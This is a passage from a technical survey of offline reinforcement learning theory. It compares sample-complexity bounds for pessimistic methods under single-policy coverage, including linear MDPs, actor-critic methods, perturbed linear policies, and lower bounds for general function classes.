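The number of samples required can be much smaller than $S^2A$, the number of entries in the transition table of a process with $S$ states and $A$ actions. With so few samples, the learner may model most of the process very poorly and still find a good policy, because it needs accurate estimates only for the states and actions that the comparator policy visits, and reliable penalties elsewhere.

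If nearly all the data come from the comparator itself, the requirement falls further. For one-step problems with at least two states, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove an error of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C_\pi-1)}{n}}+\frac Sn.$$

With $S=100$, $C_\pi=1.01$ and 10,000 samples, this is 0.02, while $\sqrt{SC_\pi/n}$ is 0.1. They conjecture a similar improvement for processes with many steps, but prove it only when $C_\pi-1$ is of order $1/n$.

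### Pessimistic value iteration with features

All these bounds grow with $S$, so they are useless for large state spaces. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the method to linear MDPs. (This is a different Jin from the one whose work on linear MDPs appears in the first section.)

Their algorithm starts with $\hat V_{H+1}=0$ and works backwards. At step $h$ it first computes a matrix from the logged features $\phi_i=\phi_h(s_i,a_i)$ of the $n$ trajectories:

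$$\Lambda_h=I+\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_i\phi_i^\top.$$

It then runs a ridge regression, which is least squares with an added penalty $\|w\|^2$ on large weights. The targets are the same as in fitted Q-iteration:

$$\hat w_h=\Lambda_h^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_i\big(r_i+\hat V_{h+1}(s_i')\big).$$

Next it subtracts an error bar from each prediction,

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\phi_h(s,a)^\top\hat w_h-\Gamma_h(s,a),\qquad \Gamma_h(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi_h(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi_h(s,a)},$$

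and clips the result to the possible range of returns, from 0 to $H-h+1$. The policy $\hat\pi$ picks the action with the largest $\hat Q_h(s,a)$, and that largest value becomes $\hat V_h(s)$, which the algorithm uses for the targets one step earlier.

With indicator features, $\Lambda_h$ is diagonal and the error bar is $\beta/\sqrt{N_h(s,a)+1}$, the same kind of penalty as before. With general features, $1/(\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi)$ acts as the number of samples in the direction of $\phi$. If the log has 10,000 samples with feature $(1,0)$ and four with feature $(0,1)$, the error bar is $0.01\beta$ for $(1,0)$, $0.45\beta$ for $(0,1)$ and $0.36\beta$ for $(0.6,0.8)$. Even a state that never appears in the log has an error bar of $0.01\beta$ if its feature is $(1,0)$.

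### Why the penalty doesn't break the next regression

Subtracting the error bar $\Gamma_h$ makes $\hat Q_h$ nonlinear in the features, since $\Gamma_h$ is the square root of a quadratic function of them. Clipping and maximizing add further nonlinearity. In earlier sections, regressions went wrong when the mean of their target fell outside the linear class.

This can't happen in a linear MDP. The rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features, so the backup of any bounded function of the next state is too. The next regression therefore has a linear target even when the penalized values are nonlinear.

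Bellman completeness does not guarantee this, because it covers only the maximum of a linear function. In the earlier two-step layout, actions $a$ and $b$ share a feature and lead to states $u$ and $v$ respectively. Suppose $u$ has three actions with features $(1,1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, $v$ has only the first and last of these, and all rewards are zero. The maximum of a linear function with weights $(w_1,w_2)$ is $|w_1|+w_2$ at both states, so the class is complete.

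Suppose the data make the error bar 0.1 for $(0,1)$ and 0.5 for the other two features. With weights $(0.1,1)$, the best penalized value is 0.9 at $u$, from the middle action, and 0.6 at $v$. Backing up these values gives 0.9 for $a$ and 0.6 for $b$. No linear function can represent both values, because $a$ and $b$ have the same feature. Without the penalty, both backed-up values would have been 1.1.

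### Only the comparator's uncertainty remains

Let $e_h=\hat Q_h-\mathcal T_h\hat Q_{h+1}$ be the error of step $h$, as in the analysis of fitted Q-iteration. The inequality from that analysis holds for any comparator $\pi$:

$$V_1^\pi(s_1)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(s_1)\;\le\;\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{d_h^\pi}[-e_h]+\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{d_h^{\hat\pi}}[e_h].$$

The second sum is the reason fitted Q-iteration needs all-policy coverage. Pessimism removes it. Suppose every error bar is valid, so that $\phi_h^\top\hat w_h$ is within $\Gamma_h$ of the true backup at every pair. After the subtraction, the estimate is never above the true backup and never more than $2\Gamma_h$ below it:

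$$-2\Gamma_h(s,a)\le e_h(s,a)\le0.$$

Clipping preserves both inequalities, because the true backup itself lies between 0 and $H-h+1$. The second sum is now at most zero, and the first is at most twice the comparator's error bars:

$$V_1^\pi(s_1)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(s_1)\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{d_h^\pi}[\Gamma_h].$$

In the earlier example of greedy learning, fitted Q-iteration passed up an exit worth 0.8 because it overestimated the value of an action missing from the log. With indicator features and a large enough $\beta$, the pessimistic algorithm gives that action the value 0, so it values the alternative to exiting at no more than 0.5. Once the log is large enough that the error bar for exiting is small, the algorithm exits.

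Jin and colleagues state the theorem for the optimal policy, but the argument never uses optimality. Nor does the condition that the error bars are valid refer to any comparator. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the inequality holds for all policies at once:

$$V_1^{\hat\pi}(s_1)\;\ge\;\sup_\pi\Big\{V_1^\pi(s_1)-2\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{d_h^\pi}[\Gamma_h]\Big\}.$$

The learner doesn't have to choose a comparator or know which policies the data cover. If the data cover an optimal policy poorly but a decent policy well, one run of the algorithm achieves the stronger of the two guarantees.

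The guarantee is also one-sided. Che writes the goal of matching the behaviour policy $\pi$ as $|V_1^\pi(s_1)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(s_1)|\le\varepsilon$. The absolute value is a mistake, because it counts doing much better than $\pi$ as failure. Che's theorem for linear MDPs is correctly one-sided.

The inequality $e_h\le0$ also gives a lower bound on the learned policy's value. The estimated value minus the true value, $\hat V_1(s_1)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(s_1)$, equals the expected sum of $e_h$ along the learned policy's own path, so $\hat V_1(s_1)\le V_1^{\hat\pi}(s_1)$. The learner can compute this bound without knowing $C_\pi$. The bound is only as reliable as the linear-MDP assumption and the choice of $\beta$, and it may be no better than zero if the error bars are large.

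Jin and colleagues' theorem also allows the logged actions to be chosen in any way, including by several different policies or by one that adapts to earlier episodes, as long as rewards and next states follow the MDP. It therefore covers a driving log from many people, which the bounds for complete trajectories under all-policy realizability do not.

### From error bars to a sample size

The error bars are valid with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

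$$\beta=c\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dHn/\delta)}$$

for a suitable constant $c$. For a fixed value function $V$, a multiplier of order $\sqrt d\,H$ would be enough. The other $\sqrt d$ appears because $\hat V_{h+1}$ depends on the same trajectories as the regression, so the bound has to hold for every function that the algorithm might produce. Describing such a function takes $d$ numbers for the weights and about $d^2$ for the matrix in the error bar. The logarithm of the number of cases is therefore of order $d^2$, and its square root is $d$.

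Now suppose the relative condition number of $\pi$ is at most $C$. With enough data $\Lambda_h$ is close to $n\Sigma_h+I$, and

$$\mathbb E_{d_h^\pi}\sqrt{\phi_h^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi_h}\;\le\;\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\big(\Lambda_h^{-1}\Sigma_h^\pi\big)}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{Cd}{n}}.$$

Multiplying by $2\beta$ and adding $H$ steps gives, without logarithms,

$$V_1^\pi(s_1)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(s_1)\;\lesssim\;dH\cdot H\sqrt{\frac{Cd}{n}}=d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt{\frac Cn},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\approx\frac{Cd^3H^4}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

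A bound on the density ratio $C_\pi$ is also sufficient, since $C_\pi$ is never smaller than the relative condition number. Jin and colleagues treat the coverage coefficient as a constant and give the error as $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt n$. If the comparator's features at each step span only $k$ dimensions, one factor of $d$ in the sample size becomes $k$.

Fitted Q-iteration with a linear class needed $C_{\mathrm{all}}\,dH^4/\varepsilon^2$ samples, which has two fewer factors of $d$ than the bound for pessimism. One of the extra factors arises because pessimism needs an error bar at every state-action pair, whereas fitted Q-iteration controls only the average error over the data. The other comes from the $d^2$ numbers that describe a penalized value function. Pessimism therefore gives the smaller bound when $C_{\mathrm{all}}$ is more than $d^2$ times as large as $C$. This never happens in the binary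 tree with indicator features, because $d$ is enormous there.

These sample sizes are large in absolute terms. For example, with $d=10$, $H=20$, $\delta=0.05$ and 100 million trajectories from the comparator itself, and assuming $c=1$, the bound on the loss is still about 13 out of a possible return of 20.

Jin and colleagues can remove the extra $\sqrt d$ from $\beta$ by splitting the trajectories into $H$ groups and using a separate group for each step, which makes the value estimate independent of the data in the next regression. But each regression then has only $n/H$ trajectories, so the sample size becomes $Cd^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$, which is an improvement only if $H$ is smaller than $d$.

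Che instead simplifies the sum of error bars to $2\beta C_\pi\,O(d/\sqrt n)$. This has a factor of $C_\pi d$ where the calculation above gives $\sqrt{C_\pi d}$, so it is looser than necessary in coverage and dimension. It also omits the factor $H$ from the sum over steps. If the data come from $\pi$ and its features point in $d$ orthogonal directions equally often, the sum is about $H\sqrt{d/n}$. For $d=10$ and $H=20$ this is $63/\sqrt n$, compared with $10/\sqrt n$ in Che's expression. With the missing $H$ restored, the sample size is of order $C_\pi^2d^4H^4/\varepsilon^2$, which is $C_\pi d$ times the one derived here.

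### Weighting samples by their noise

Ridge regression gives every sample the same weight, even though some targets are much noisier than others. Suppose we estimate one number from 100 samples with standard deviation 1 and 100 with standard deviation 10. The plain average has a standard error of 0.50. Weighting each sample by one over its variance reduces the standard error to 0.10.

Two papers from 2022 apply this idea to linear MDPs: *Near-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation* (Yin, Duan and colleagues) and *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Xiong, Zhong and colleagues). Let $\sigma_h^2(s,a)$ be the variance of the optimal value at the next state, or 1 if that is larger. The weighted matrix is

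$$\Lambda_h^\sigma=I+\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\phi_i\phi_i^\top}{\sigma_h^2(s_i,a_i)}.$$

Up to logarithms and terms that shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$, the loss against the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is then at most of order

$$\sqrt d\,\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{d_h^{\pi^*}}\sqrt{\phi_h^\top(\Lambda_h^\sigma)^{-1}\phi_h}.$$

The multiplier is now $\sqrt d$ instead of $dH$, with the noise level inside the matrix. To convert this into a sample size, suppose that the density ratio of $\pi^*$ is at most $C$. Writing $\phi_h$ as $\sigma_h$ times $\phi_h/\sigma_h$ and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

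$$\mathbb E_{d_h^{\pi^*}}\sqrt{\phi_h^\top(\Lambda_h^\sigma)^{-1}\phi_h}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{d_h^{\pi^*}}[\sigma_h^2]}\,\sqrt{\frac{Cd}{n}}.$$

As in the tabular case, the variances along the path of $\pi^*$ add up to order $H^2$ over the episode, so the sum of their square roots is at most of order $H^{3/2}$. The error is then of order $dH^{3/2}\sqrt{C/n}$, so reaching error $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $Cd^2H^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples. If only the relative condition number is bounded, the weighted covariances may not satisfy the same coverage bound. Applying the bound $\sigma_h\le H$ everywhere then gives a sample size of order $Cd^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$.

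| Method | Trajectories, without constants and logarithms | Coverage needed beyond the comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Table, penalty $H/\sqrt N$ | $CSH^4/\varepsilon^2$ | none |
| Table, variance-based penalty | $CSH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | none |
| Linear MDP, equal weights | $Cd^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | none |
| Linear MDP, equal weights, split data | $Cd^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$ | none |
| Linear MDP, variance weights | $Cd^2H^3/\varepsilon^2$ | every feature direction |

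For $C=d=10$ and $H=20$, the three linear entries are $1.6\times10^9$, $3.2\times10^9$ and $8\times10^6$, each divided by $\varepsilon^2$.

The improvement from variance weighting requires stronger coverage. Both papers assume that the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $\Sigma_h$ is positive at every step, and that $n$ exceeds a threshold that grows as $\lambda$ shrinks. The learner needs this data to estimate the variances, and it also needs $\hat V_{h+1}$ to be close to the optimal value function $V_{h+1}^*$. Since $V_{h+1}^*$ doesn't depend on the dataset, a multiplier of order $\sqrt d$ is enough for its part of the error, but the remaining part is small only if $\hat V_{h+1}$ is accurate.

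So the leading term depends only on how well the data cover the optimal policy, but the theorem applies only if the data cover every feature direction. If an action that no good policy takes has a feature direction of its own and never appears in the log, then $\lambda=0$ and the sharper bound doesn't apply, though the equal-weight bound still does.

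## Does Bellman completeness suffice when the data cover only one policy?

Bellman completeness suffices for linear function classes, for which a polynomial-time algorithm exists, but not for general classes, even if the class contains only four functions. The two cases differ in whether completeness also lets the learner evaluate policies other than the optimal one.

Bellman completeness is not enough for the penalty method of Jin and colleagues because, as the previous section showed, its penalized values are nonlinear and their Bellman backups can fall outside the function class. Later methods keep every value estimate inside the class and apply pessimism only when choosing among the estimates.

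### The lowest value that fits the data

For each policy in a class $\Pi$, the learner can collect all the functions in the function class that roughly satisfy the policy's Bellman equation on the data, and find the lowest value that any of them gives to the start of the episode. It then picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) analysed this method for discounted problems in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

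Write $f(s,\pi)$ for the average of $f(s,a)$ over the actions of $\pi$. The test for a function $f$ and a policy $\pi$ uses the squared loss

$$L(g,f,\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(g(s_i,a_i)-r_i-\gamma f(s_i',\pi)\big)^2,\qquad \mathcal E(f,\pi)=L(f,f,\pi)-\min_{g\in\mathcal F}L(g,f,\pi).$$

The subtraction removes the noise from random next states, as in Chen and Jiang's self-consistent variant of fitted Q-iteration. The learner then returns

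$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \min_{f\in\mathcal F:\ \mathcal E(f,\pi)\le\varepsilon_0} f(s_1,\pi),$$

with a threshold $\varepsilon_0$ of order $V_{\max}^2\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)/n$.

In the earlier example, fitted Q-iteration passed up an exit worth 0.8 because it overestimated the value of an action $b$ that never occurs in the log. With enough data, the lowest value among functions that pass the test is close to 0.8 for the policy that exits and close to 0.5 for the policy that enters and then plays $c$. For the policy that enters and plays $b$, the lowest value is 0, because functions with any value for $b$ pass the test. The learner exits because that policy has the largest of these lowest values.

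The proof is short. With high probability $Q^\pi$ passes the test for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$, so the lowest value is never above the true one. Let $f$ be the function that gives a comparator $\pi$ its lowest value. The learned policy's lowest value is at least $f(s_1,\pi)$, because the learner picked the highest. Hence

$$V^\pi(s_1)-V^{\hat\pi}(s_1)\;\le\;V^\pi(s_1)-f(s_1,\pi)\;=\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{d^\pi}\big[\mathcal T^\pi f-f\big],$$

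where $d^\pi$ is the discounted occupancy of $\pi$. Only the comparator's own path appears on the right. Since $f$ passed the test, its Bellman error on the data is small, and a coverage coefficient $C$ for $\pi$ alone converts this into

$$V^\pi(s_1)-V^{\hat\pi}(s_1)\;\lesssim\;\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For rewards in $[0,1]$, the sample size is of order $C\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$, where $C$ is the largest ratio of the squared Bellman error under the comparator to that under the data. This ratio never exceeds the density ratio. The best bound under all-policy coverage has the same form, with $C_{\mathrm{all}}$ in place of $C$ and without $|\Pi|$.

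If the behaviour policy generated all the data and belongs to $\Pi$, its $C$ is 1, so the learned policy cannot be much worse than the behaviour policy. For comparator policies that the data only partly cover, Xie and colleagues prove a bound with an extra term for the uncovered part. This term vanishes if all the functions that pass the test for the comparator agree. The split into covered and uncovered parts is used only in the proof, so it needs no tuning.

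But searching over all policies is intractable, so Xie and colleagues also analyse a version that alternates between two steps. The first step finds a function that gives the current policy a low value while roughly passing the test, and the second shifts the policy towards actions to which this function assigns high values. The error shrinks only like $n^{-1/5}$ in general and $n^{-1/3}$ for linear classes. After $T$ rounds the policy depends on up to $T$ functions, so the number of policies the proof must cover grows like $|\mathcal F|^T$. Halving the error takes 32 times as much data at the $n^{-1/5}$ rate, compared with four times at the $n^{-1/2}$ rate.

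### A tractable version for linear classes

*Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill, 2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that keeps the $n^{-1/2}$ rate. An actor proposes policies, and a critic evaluates each one pessimistically.

Given a policy, the critic works with the usual regressions but may shift each weight vector:

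$$w_h=\hat w_h(w_{h+1})+\xi_h,\qquad \sqrt{\xi_h^\top\Lambda_h\xi_h}\le\alpha.$$

Here $\hat w_h(w_{h+1})$ is the ridge regression for that policy, and $\Lambda_h$ is the matrix of logged features from the penalty method. The critic minimizes the estimated value of $s_1$ over the shifts, which is a convex problem. At any single state-action pair, the largest possible shift has the same form as the penalty method's error bar, with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$, but the estimate stays linear.

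The actor adds the critic's weights to a running total $\theta_h$ and plays the softmax policy with score $\phi_h(s,a)^\top\theta_h$. After $T$ rounds the algorithm returns one of the $T$ policies at random.

To see why this works, note that the critic's estimate is the exact value of the current policy in a modified process, with the same transitions and slightly different rewards. In these modified processes, the softmax updates ensure that the actor's average value comes close to that of any fixed policy. The critic's pessimism ensures that each of the actor's policies is worth at least as much in the true process as in the modified one. Only the comparator's value might be lower in the modified process than in the true one, and the coverage of the comparator limits that difference. If the largest possible return is 1, the result is

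$$V_1^\pi(s_1)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(s_1)\;\le\;2\alpha\sum_{h=1}^H\sqrt{(\bar\phi_h^\pi)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\bar\phi_h^\pi}\;+\;4H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{T}},$$

with $\alpha$ of order $\sqrt d$ up to logarithms. More computation shrinks the last term. The inequality holds for all comparators at once, including policies that are not softmax policies.

For returns up to $H$ and $n$ trajectories, the first term becomes $H^2\sqrt{d\,m_\pi/n}$, where $m_\pi$ is the mean-feature coefficient. The sample size is then of order

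$$\frac{m_\pi\,d\,H^4}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

This is the fitted Q-iteration bound with $m_\pi$ in place of $C_{\mathrm{all}}$, and it has two fewer factors of $d$ than the penalty method's $Cd^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$. One factor disappears because a linear estimate takes only $d$ numbers to describe, while a penalized one takes about $d^2$. The other disappears because the critic is pessimistic only about the value of the start state, so only the comparator's average feature matters. For $m_\pi=C=d=10$ and $H=20$, the requirement falls from $1.6\times10^9/\varepsilon^2$ to $1.6\times10^7/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

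Zanette and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches the first term up to logarithms, even in linear MDPs. Under their scaling, a single reward can be as large as the whole return, so the lower bound doesn't contradict the $H^3$ that variance weighting achieves when each reward lies between 0 and 1.

### Why both methods need completeness for each policy

The test of Xie and colleagues subtracts the smallest loss that any function in the class achieves on the targets for $f$ and $\pi$. If $\mathcal T^\pi f$ lies outside the class, the test subtracts too much and can accept functions that are badly wrong. In the discounted two-state example with $\gamma=\tfrac56$, it would accept every weight. The critic of Zanette and colleagues has the same problem, because it regresses on the backup of its own estimate under each policy the actor proposes.

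The first theorem therefore assumes policy completeness for all policies in $\Pi$, and the second assumes it for softmax policies. Bellman completeness doesn't imply this condition, as the three-action example in the first section showed for softmax policies.

### Linear policies come for free

Golowich and Moitra found that Bellman completeness does imply policy completeness for a different set of policies, if the class is linear. A linear policy $\pi_w$ picks the action that maximizes $\phi_h(s,a)^\top w$ for some weight vector $w$.

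Leaving out the rewards, which are linear themselves, completeness provides for every $w$ a vector $\mathcal T_h^\circ w$ with

$$\mathbb E_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\Big[\max_{a'}\phi_{h+1}(s',a')^\top w\Big]=\phi_h(s,a)^\top\,\mathcal T_h^\circ w .$$

Now vary $w$ slightly and differentiate both sides. The derivative of the maximum is the feature vector of the maximizing action, so

$$\mathbb E_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[\phi_{h+1}(s',\pi_w(s'))\big]=J_w^\top\phi_h(s,a),$$

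where $J_w$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\mathcal T_h^\circ$ at $w$. The average next feature under $\pi_w$ is a linear function of the current feature. The backup under $\pi_w$ of *any* linear function, including ones for which $\pi_w$ is not greedy, is therefore linear too. (Ties between actions can spoil the derivative at some weights. The random perturbation below smooths them out.)

Linear policies don't suit the actor, though, because its guarantee depends on gradual policy changes, and a tiny change in a linear policy's weights can switch the action at many states at once. Softmax policies change gradually, but their backups can fall outside the class. Golowich and Moitra add random noise to the weights of a linear policy. The perturbed policy draws a vector from a normal distribution with mean $w$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, then takes the action with the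 highest estimated value under that vector. This policy is an average of linear policies, so its backups are averages of linear functions and stay in the class. Its action probabilities also change smoothly with $w$.

In the three-action example, state $u$ has features 1, 0 and $-1$, and $v$ has 1, 1 and $-1$. A perturbed policy with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 draws a positive number 84% of the time and then picks an action with feature 1 at either state. Otherwise it picks the action with feature $-1$. It never picks the action with feature 0, which made the backups differ under softmax policies. The average feature is 0.68 at both states, so the backups agree.

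The rest of the algorithm follows Zanette and colleagues, except that the critic estimates the average features of perturbed policies by drawing random weight vectors. It does this because these policies have no simple formula for their action probabilities.

### The bound and what it assumes

Let $N$ be the total number of logged transitions, and let $B$ bound the length of every weight vector whose function stays in $[-1,1]$. With zero inherent Bellman error, Golowich and Moitra bound the loss against any policy $\pi$, up to logarithms and an optimization error that more rounds reduce, by order

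$$\frac{BHd}{\sqrt N}\,\mathscr C_{\mathcal D,\pi},\qquad \mathscr C_{\mathcal D,\pi}=\sum_{h=1}^H\sqrt{N\,(\bar\phi_h^\pi)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\,\bar\phi_h^\pi}.$$

This was the first guarantee for linear Bellman completeness under single-policy coverage. With $n$ trajectories, $N=nH$ and $\mathscr C_{\mathcal D,\pi}$ is at most about $H^{3/2}\sqrt{m_\pi}$, so the sample size is of order $m_\pi B^2d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$.

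| Method for linear classes | Completeness required for | Trajectories, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | linear MDP | $Cd^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Zanette and colleagues | softmax policies | $m_\pi dH^4/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Golowich and Moitra | optimal backups | $m_\pi B^2d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ |

The constant $B$ is at least 1. In the tabular case it is $\sqrt d$, so the last row becomes $m_\pi d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$. One factor of $d$ probably comes from a loose step in the proof. The critic's error bar involves the square root of a sum of two terms, each of order $d$ up to logarithms, but Golowich and Moitra bound this square root by order $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$. If $B$ is at most $\sqrt d$, tightening that step would give $m_\pi B^2dH^4/\varepsilon^2$.

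The theorem allows data collected adaptively by any mixture of policies. It assumes that logged rewards are exactly linear in the features and contain no noise. The no-noise assumption seems harmless, because bounded reward noise would enter the proof in the same way as noise from random next states, which the proof already handles.

The number of rounds is polynomial but large. For $d=10$, $H=20$, $B=\sqrt{10}$ and an optimization error of 1, the theorem's settings require about 810,000 rounds, and the critic solves a convex problem in each round.

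### Model error costs its square root

Now suppose that completeness holds only approximately, with inherent Bellman error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}$. The proof differentiates an equation that now holds only up to an error of this size. A small function can still have a steep slope, so its derivative may be large. Averaging over noise of width $\sigma$ limits the slope to about $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}/\sigma$, which suggests a large $\sigma$. But the noise also makes the actor choose worse actions, at a cost proportional to $\sigma$. Ignoring other factors, the total loss is

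$$\sigma+\frac{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}}{\sigma},$$

and its minimum, at $\sigma=\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}}$, is $2\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}}$. For $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}=10^{-4}$ this is 0.02, or 200 times the model error.

With all its factors, the theorem adds a term of order

$$d^{3/2}BH\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}}\,\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}})\,\big(H+\mathscr C_{\mathcal D,\pi}\big),$$

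and it applies only if $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}$ is below a small constant times $1/(B^2H^2d^3)$. For $d=10$, $H=20$ and $B=\sqrt{10}$, taking the hidden constant to be 1, this term is smaller than the largest possible return only when $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}$ is below about $6\times10^{-10}$. In practice, then, the guarantee requires nearly exact completeness.

Under all-policy coverage, the loss grows only linearly in the inherent Bellman error. Golowich and Moitra note that the dependence is also linear in online learning, because the learner can collect more data where it needs them. Under policy completeness, the bound of Zanette and colleagues also grows linearly in $\nu$, the error with which the class approximates backups at each step.

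Golowich and Moitra prove that no algorithm can avoid a square-root dependence on the inherent Bellman error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}$ under single-policy coverage. For every algorithm, there is a problem with two steps, two features and four actions on which it does worse than the comparator policy by at least order $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}}+1/\sqrt n$, even though the comparator's coverage parameter is a constant, about 4.2.

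A simplified version shows the mechanism. The reward at the second step is linear in two features. The data reveal that the second coefficient is 1, but not whether the first is 1 or $-1$. With $\epsilon$ for the model error, the agent may find itself in either of two states:

| | First action's features | Second action's features |
|---|---|---|
| State $x$ | $(1,\,1-\epsilon/2)$ | $(-1,\,1+\epsilon/2)$ |
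| State $x'$ | $(1,\,1+\epsilon/2)$ | $(-1,\,1-\epsilon/2)$ |

A policy that picks each action half the time has average feature $(0,1)$ and earns 1, whatever the unknown coefficient is. A policy that maximizes the known feature picks the second action at $x$ and the first at $x'$. If the unknown coefficient has the wrong sign, this policy earns only $\epsilon/2$, so it loses almost the whole reward because of a difference of size $\epsilon$ in the features.

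Mixing the actions equally solves this problem, but Golowich and Moitra add a chain of about $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ further states, along which the gap in the known feature grows in steps of order $\epsilon$ until it reaches order $\sqrt\epsilon$. At the far end, equal mixing loses reward of order $\sqrt\epsilon$. To avoid that loss, the policy must shift from equal mixing to the better known action along the chain, changing its probabilities by about $\sqrt\epsilon$ per state on average. But neighbouring states have almost the same features, so the true process can replace a state with its neighbour while keeping the inherent Bellman error at order $\epsilon$, and this change can't be detected from the data. The replacement leaves the policy exposed to the unknown coefficient by about $\sqrt\epsilon$.

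The proof guarantees a loss of only about $0.003\sqrt{\epsilon}$, which exceeds $\epsilon$ only when $\epsilon$ is below $8\times10^{-6}$. The comparator here is also not the optimal policy, and Golowich and Moitra leave open whether the loss can be linear in the model error when the data cover an optimal policy.

### Four functions are not enough

Linear classes are the exception. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove that $Q^*$-realizability, Bellman completeness and coverage of the optimal policy are together insufficient for general classes. Their class contains four functions, and the coverage coefficient is constant. Still, every algorithm needs at least order

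$$\frac1\varepsilon\,\min\Big\{\sqrt S,\ \frac1{\Delta^2}\Big\}$$

samples, where $S$ is the number of states and $\Delta$ is the value gap, the smallest difference in $Q^*$ between the best and second-best action at any state. Since $S$ can be arbitrarily large and $\Delta$ arbitrarily small, no polynomial in $\log|\mathcal F|$, $H$, $1/\varepsilon$ and the coverage coefficient is sufficient.

In their process the agent first chooses between $u$ and $v$. One of these pays 1 with probability $\tfrac12$ and leads to a random state in a group $W_A$. The other pays 1 with probability $\tfrac12+\Delta$ and leads to a random state in a group $W_B$. The two groups are equally large, and the learner doesn't know which states belong to which. From $W_A$ the agent moves on to a state $s_A$, and from $W_B$ to $s_B$, where it takes one last action:

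| Last action | Reward at $s_A$ | Reward at $s_B$ |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x$ and $y$, in an unknown order | 1 and $-2$ | 0 and $-2$ |

(Rescaling brings the rewards into $[0,1]$ without affecting the argument.)

The behaviour policy picks $u$ and $v$ equally often and always ends with $z$. The optimal policy takes the slightly better first action, reaches $s_B$ and plays $z$, so its coverage coefficient is 2. Nothing in the data distinguishes $x$ from $y$. At $s_A$, guessing between them earns $-\tfrac12$ on average, and $z$ earns 0. The learner should therefore reach $s_B$ and end with $z$.

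It is hard to tell whether $u$ or $v$ leads there. The learner can find out from the first rewards, but only after about $1/\Delta^2$ samples. It could also look for a middle state that appears both after a first action and at the start of another transition, since the second transition shows whether the state leads to $s_A$ or $s_B$. With separate transitions, such matches become likely only after about $\sqrt S$ samples. A learner with neither clue has to guess, and a wrong guess lowers the learned policy's value by $1+\Delta$.

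The proof shows that, for a billion states and a negligible $\Delta$, no algorithm can bring the expected loss below $\tfrac14$ using fewer than about 6,400 transitions per step. To get the factor $1/\varepsilon$, Liu and colleagues add a start state from which the agent enters this process with probability $4\varepsilon$ and otherwise receives no reward, so only a fraction $4\varepsilon$ of the data is useful.

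In most problems, a learner that can't tell two actions apart loses only their difference in value, $\Delta$. Here the two first actions differ by $\Delta$ only if the learner plays optimally afterwards. Under all-policy coverage, the data would include $x$ and $y$, so the learner could earn 1 at $s_A$ as well and would lose only $\Delta$ by choosing the wrong first action. This is consistent with the positive result for fitted Q-iteration.

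The four functions combine two options for the first step with two for the last, and all of them assign the value 1 to every middle state. Under either last-step option, the best action is worth 1 at both $s_A$ and $s_B$, so backing it up gives 1 at every middle state, whatever the hidden groups are. Backing up that value gives the first reward plus 1, which is one of the two first-step options. The class is therefore Bellman complete.

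### Complete trajectories do not help

With complete trajectories, a single episode would show whether $u$ leads to $s_A$ or $s_B$. Liu and colleagues prevent this by repeating the middle step many times, a method taken from Jia and colleagues. At each repeat, one action moves to a random state in the same group with no penalty, and the other moves to a random state from both groups with a penalty of 2. The behaviour policy picks each action half the time, and the optimal policy never picks the one with the penalty.

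After one costly action, the rest of the episode carries no information about the first choice. For $H=20$, only one in about 65,000 episodes through this process avoids the costly action throughout. The coverage coefficient is still at most 4, because the costly action keeps refilling both groups. The number of trajectories needed is at least of order

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon\,\mathrm{poly}(H)}\min\Big\{2^H,\ \sqrt S,\ \frac1{\Delta^2}\Big\}.$$

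### What linearity adds

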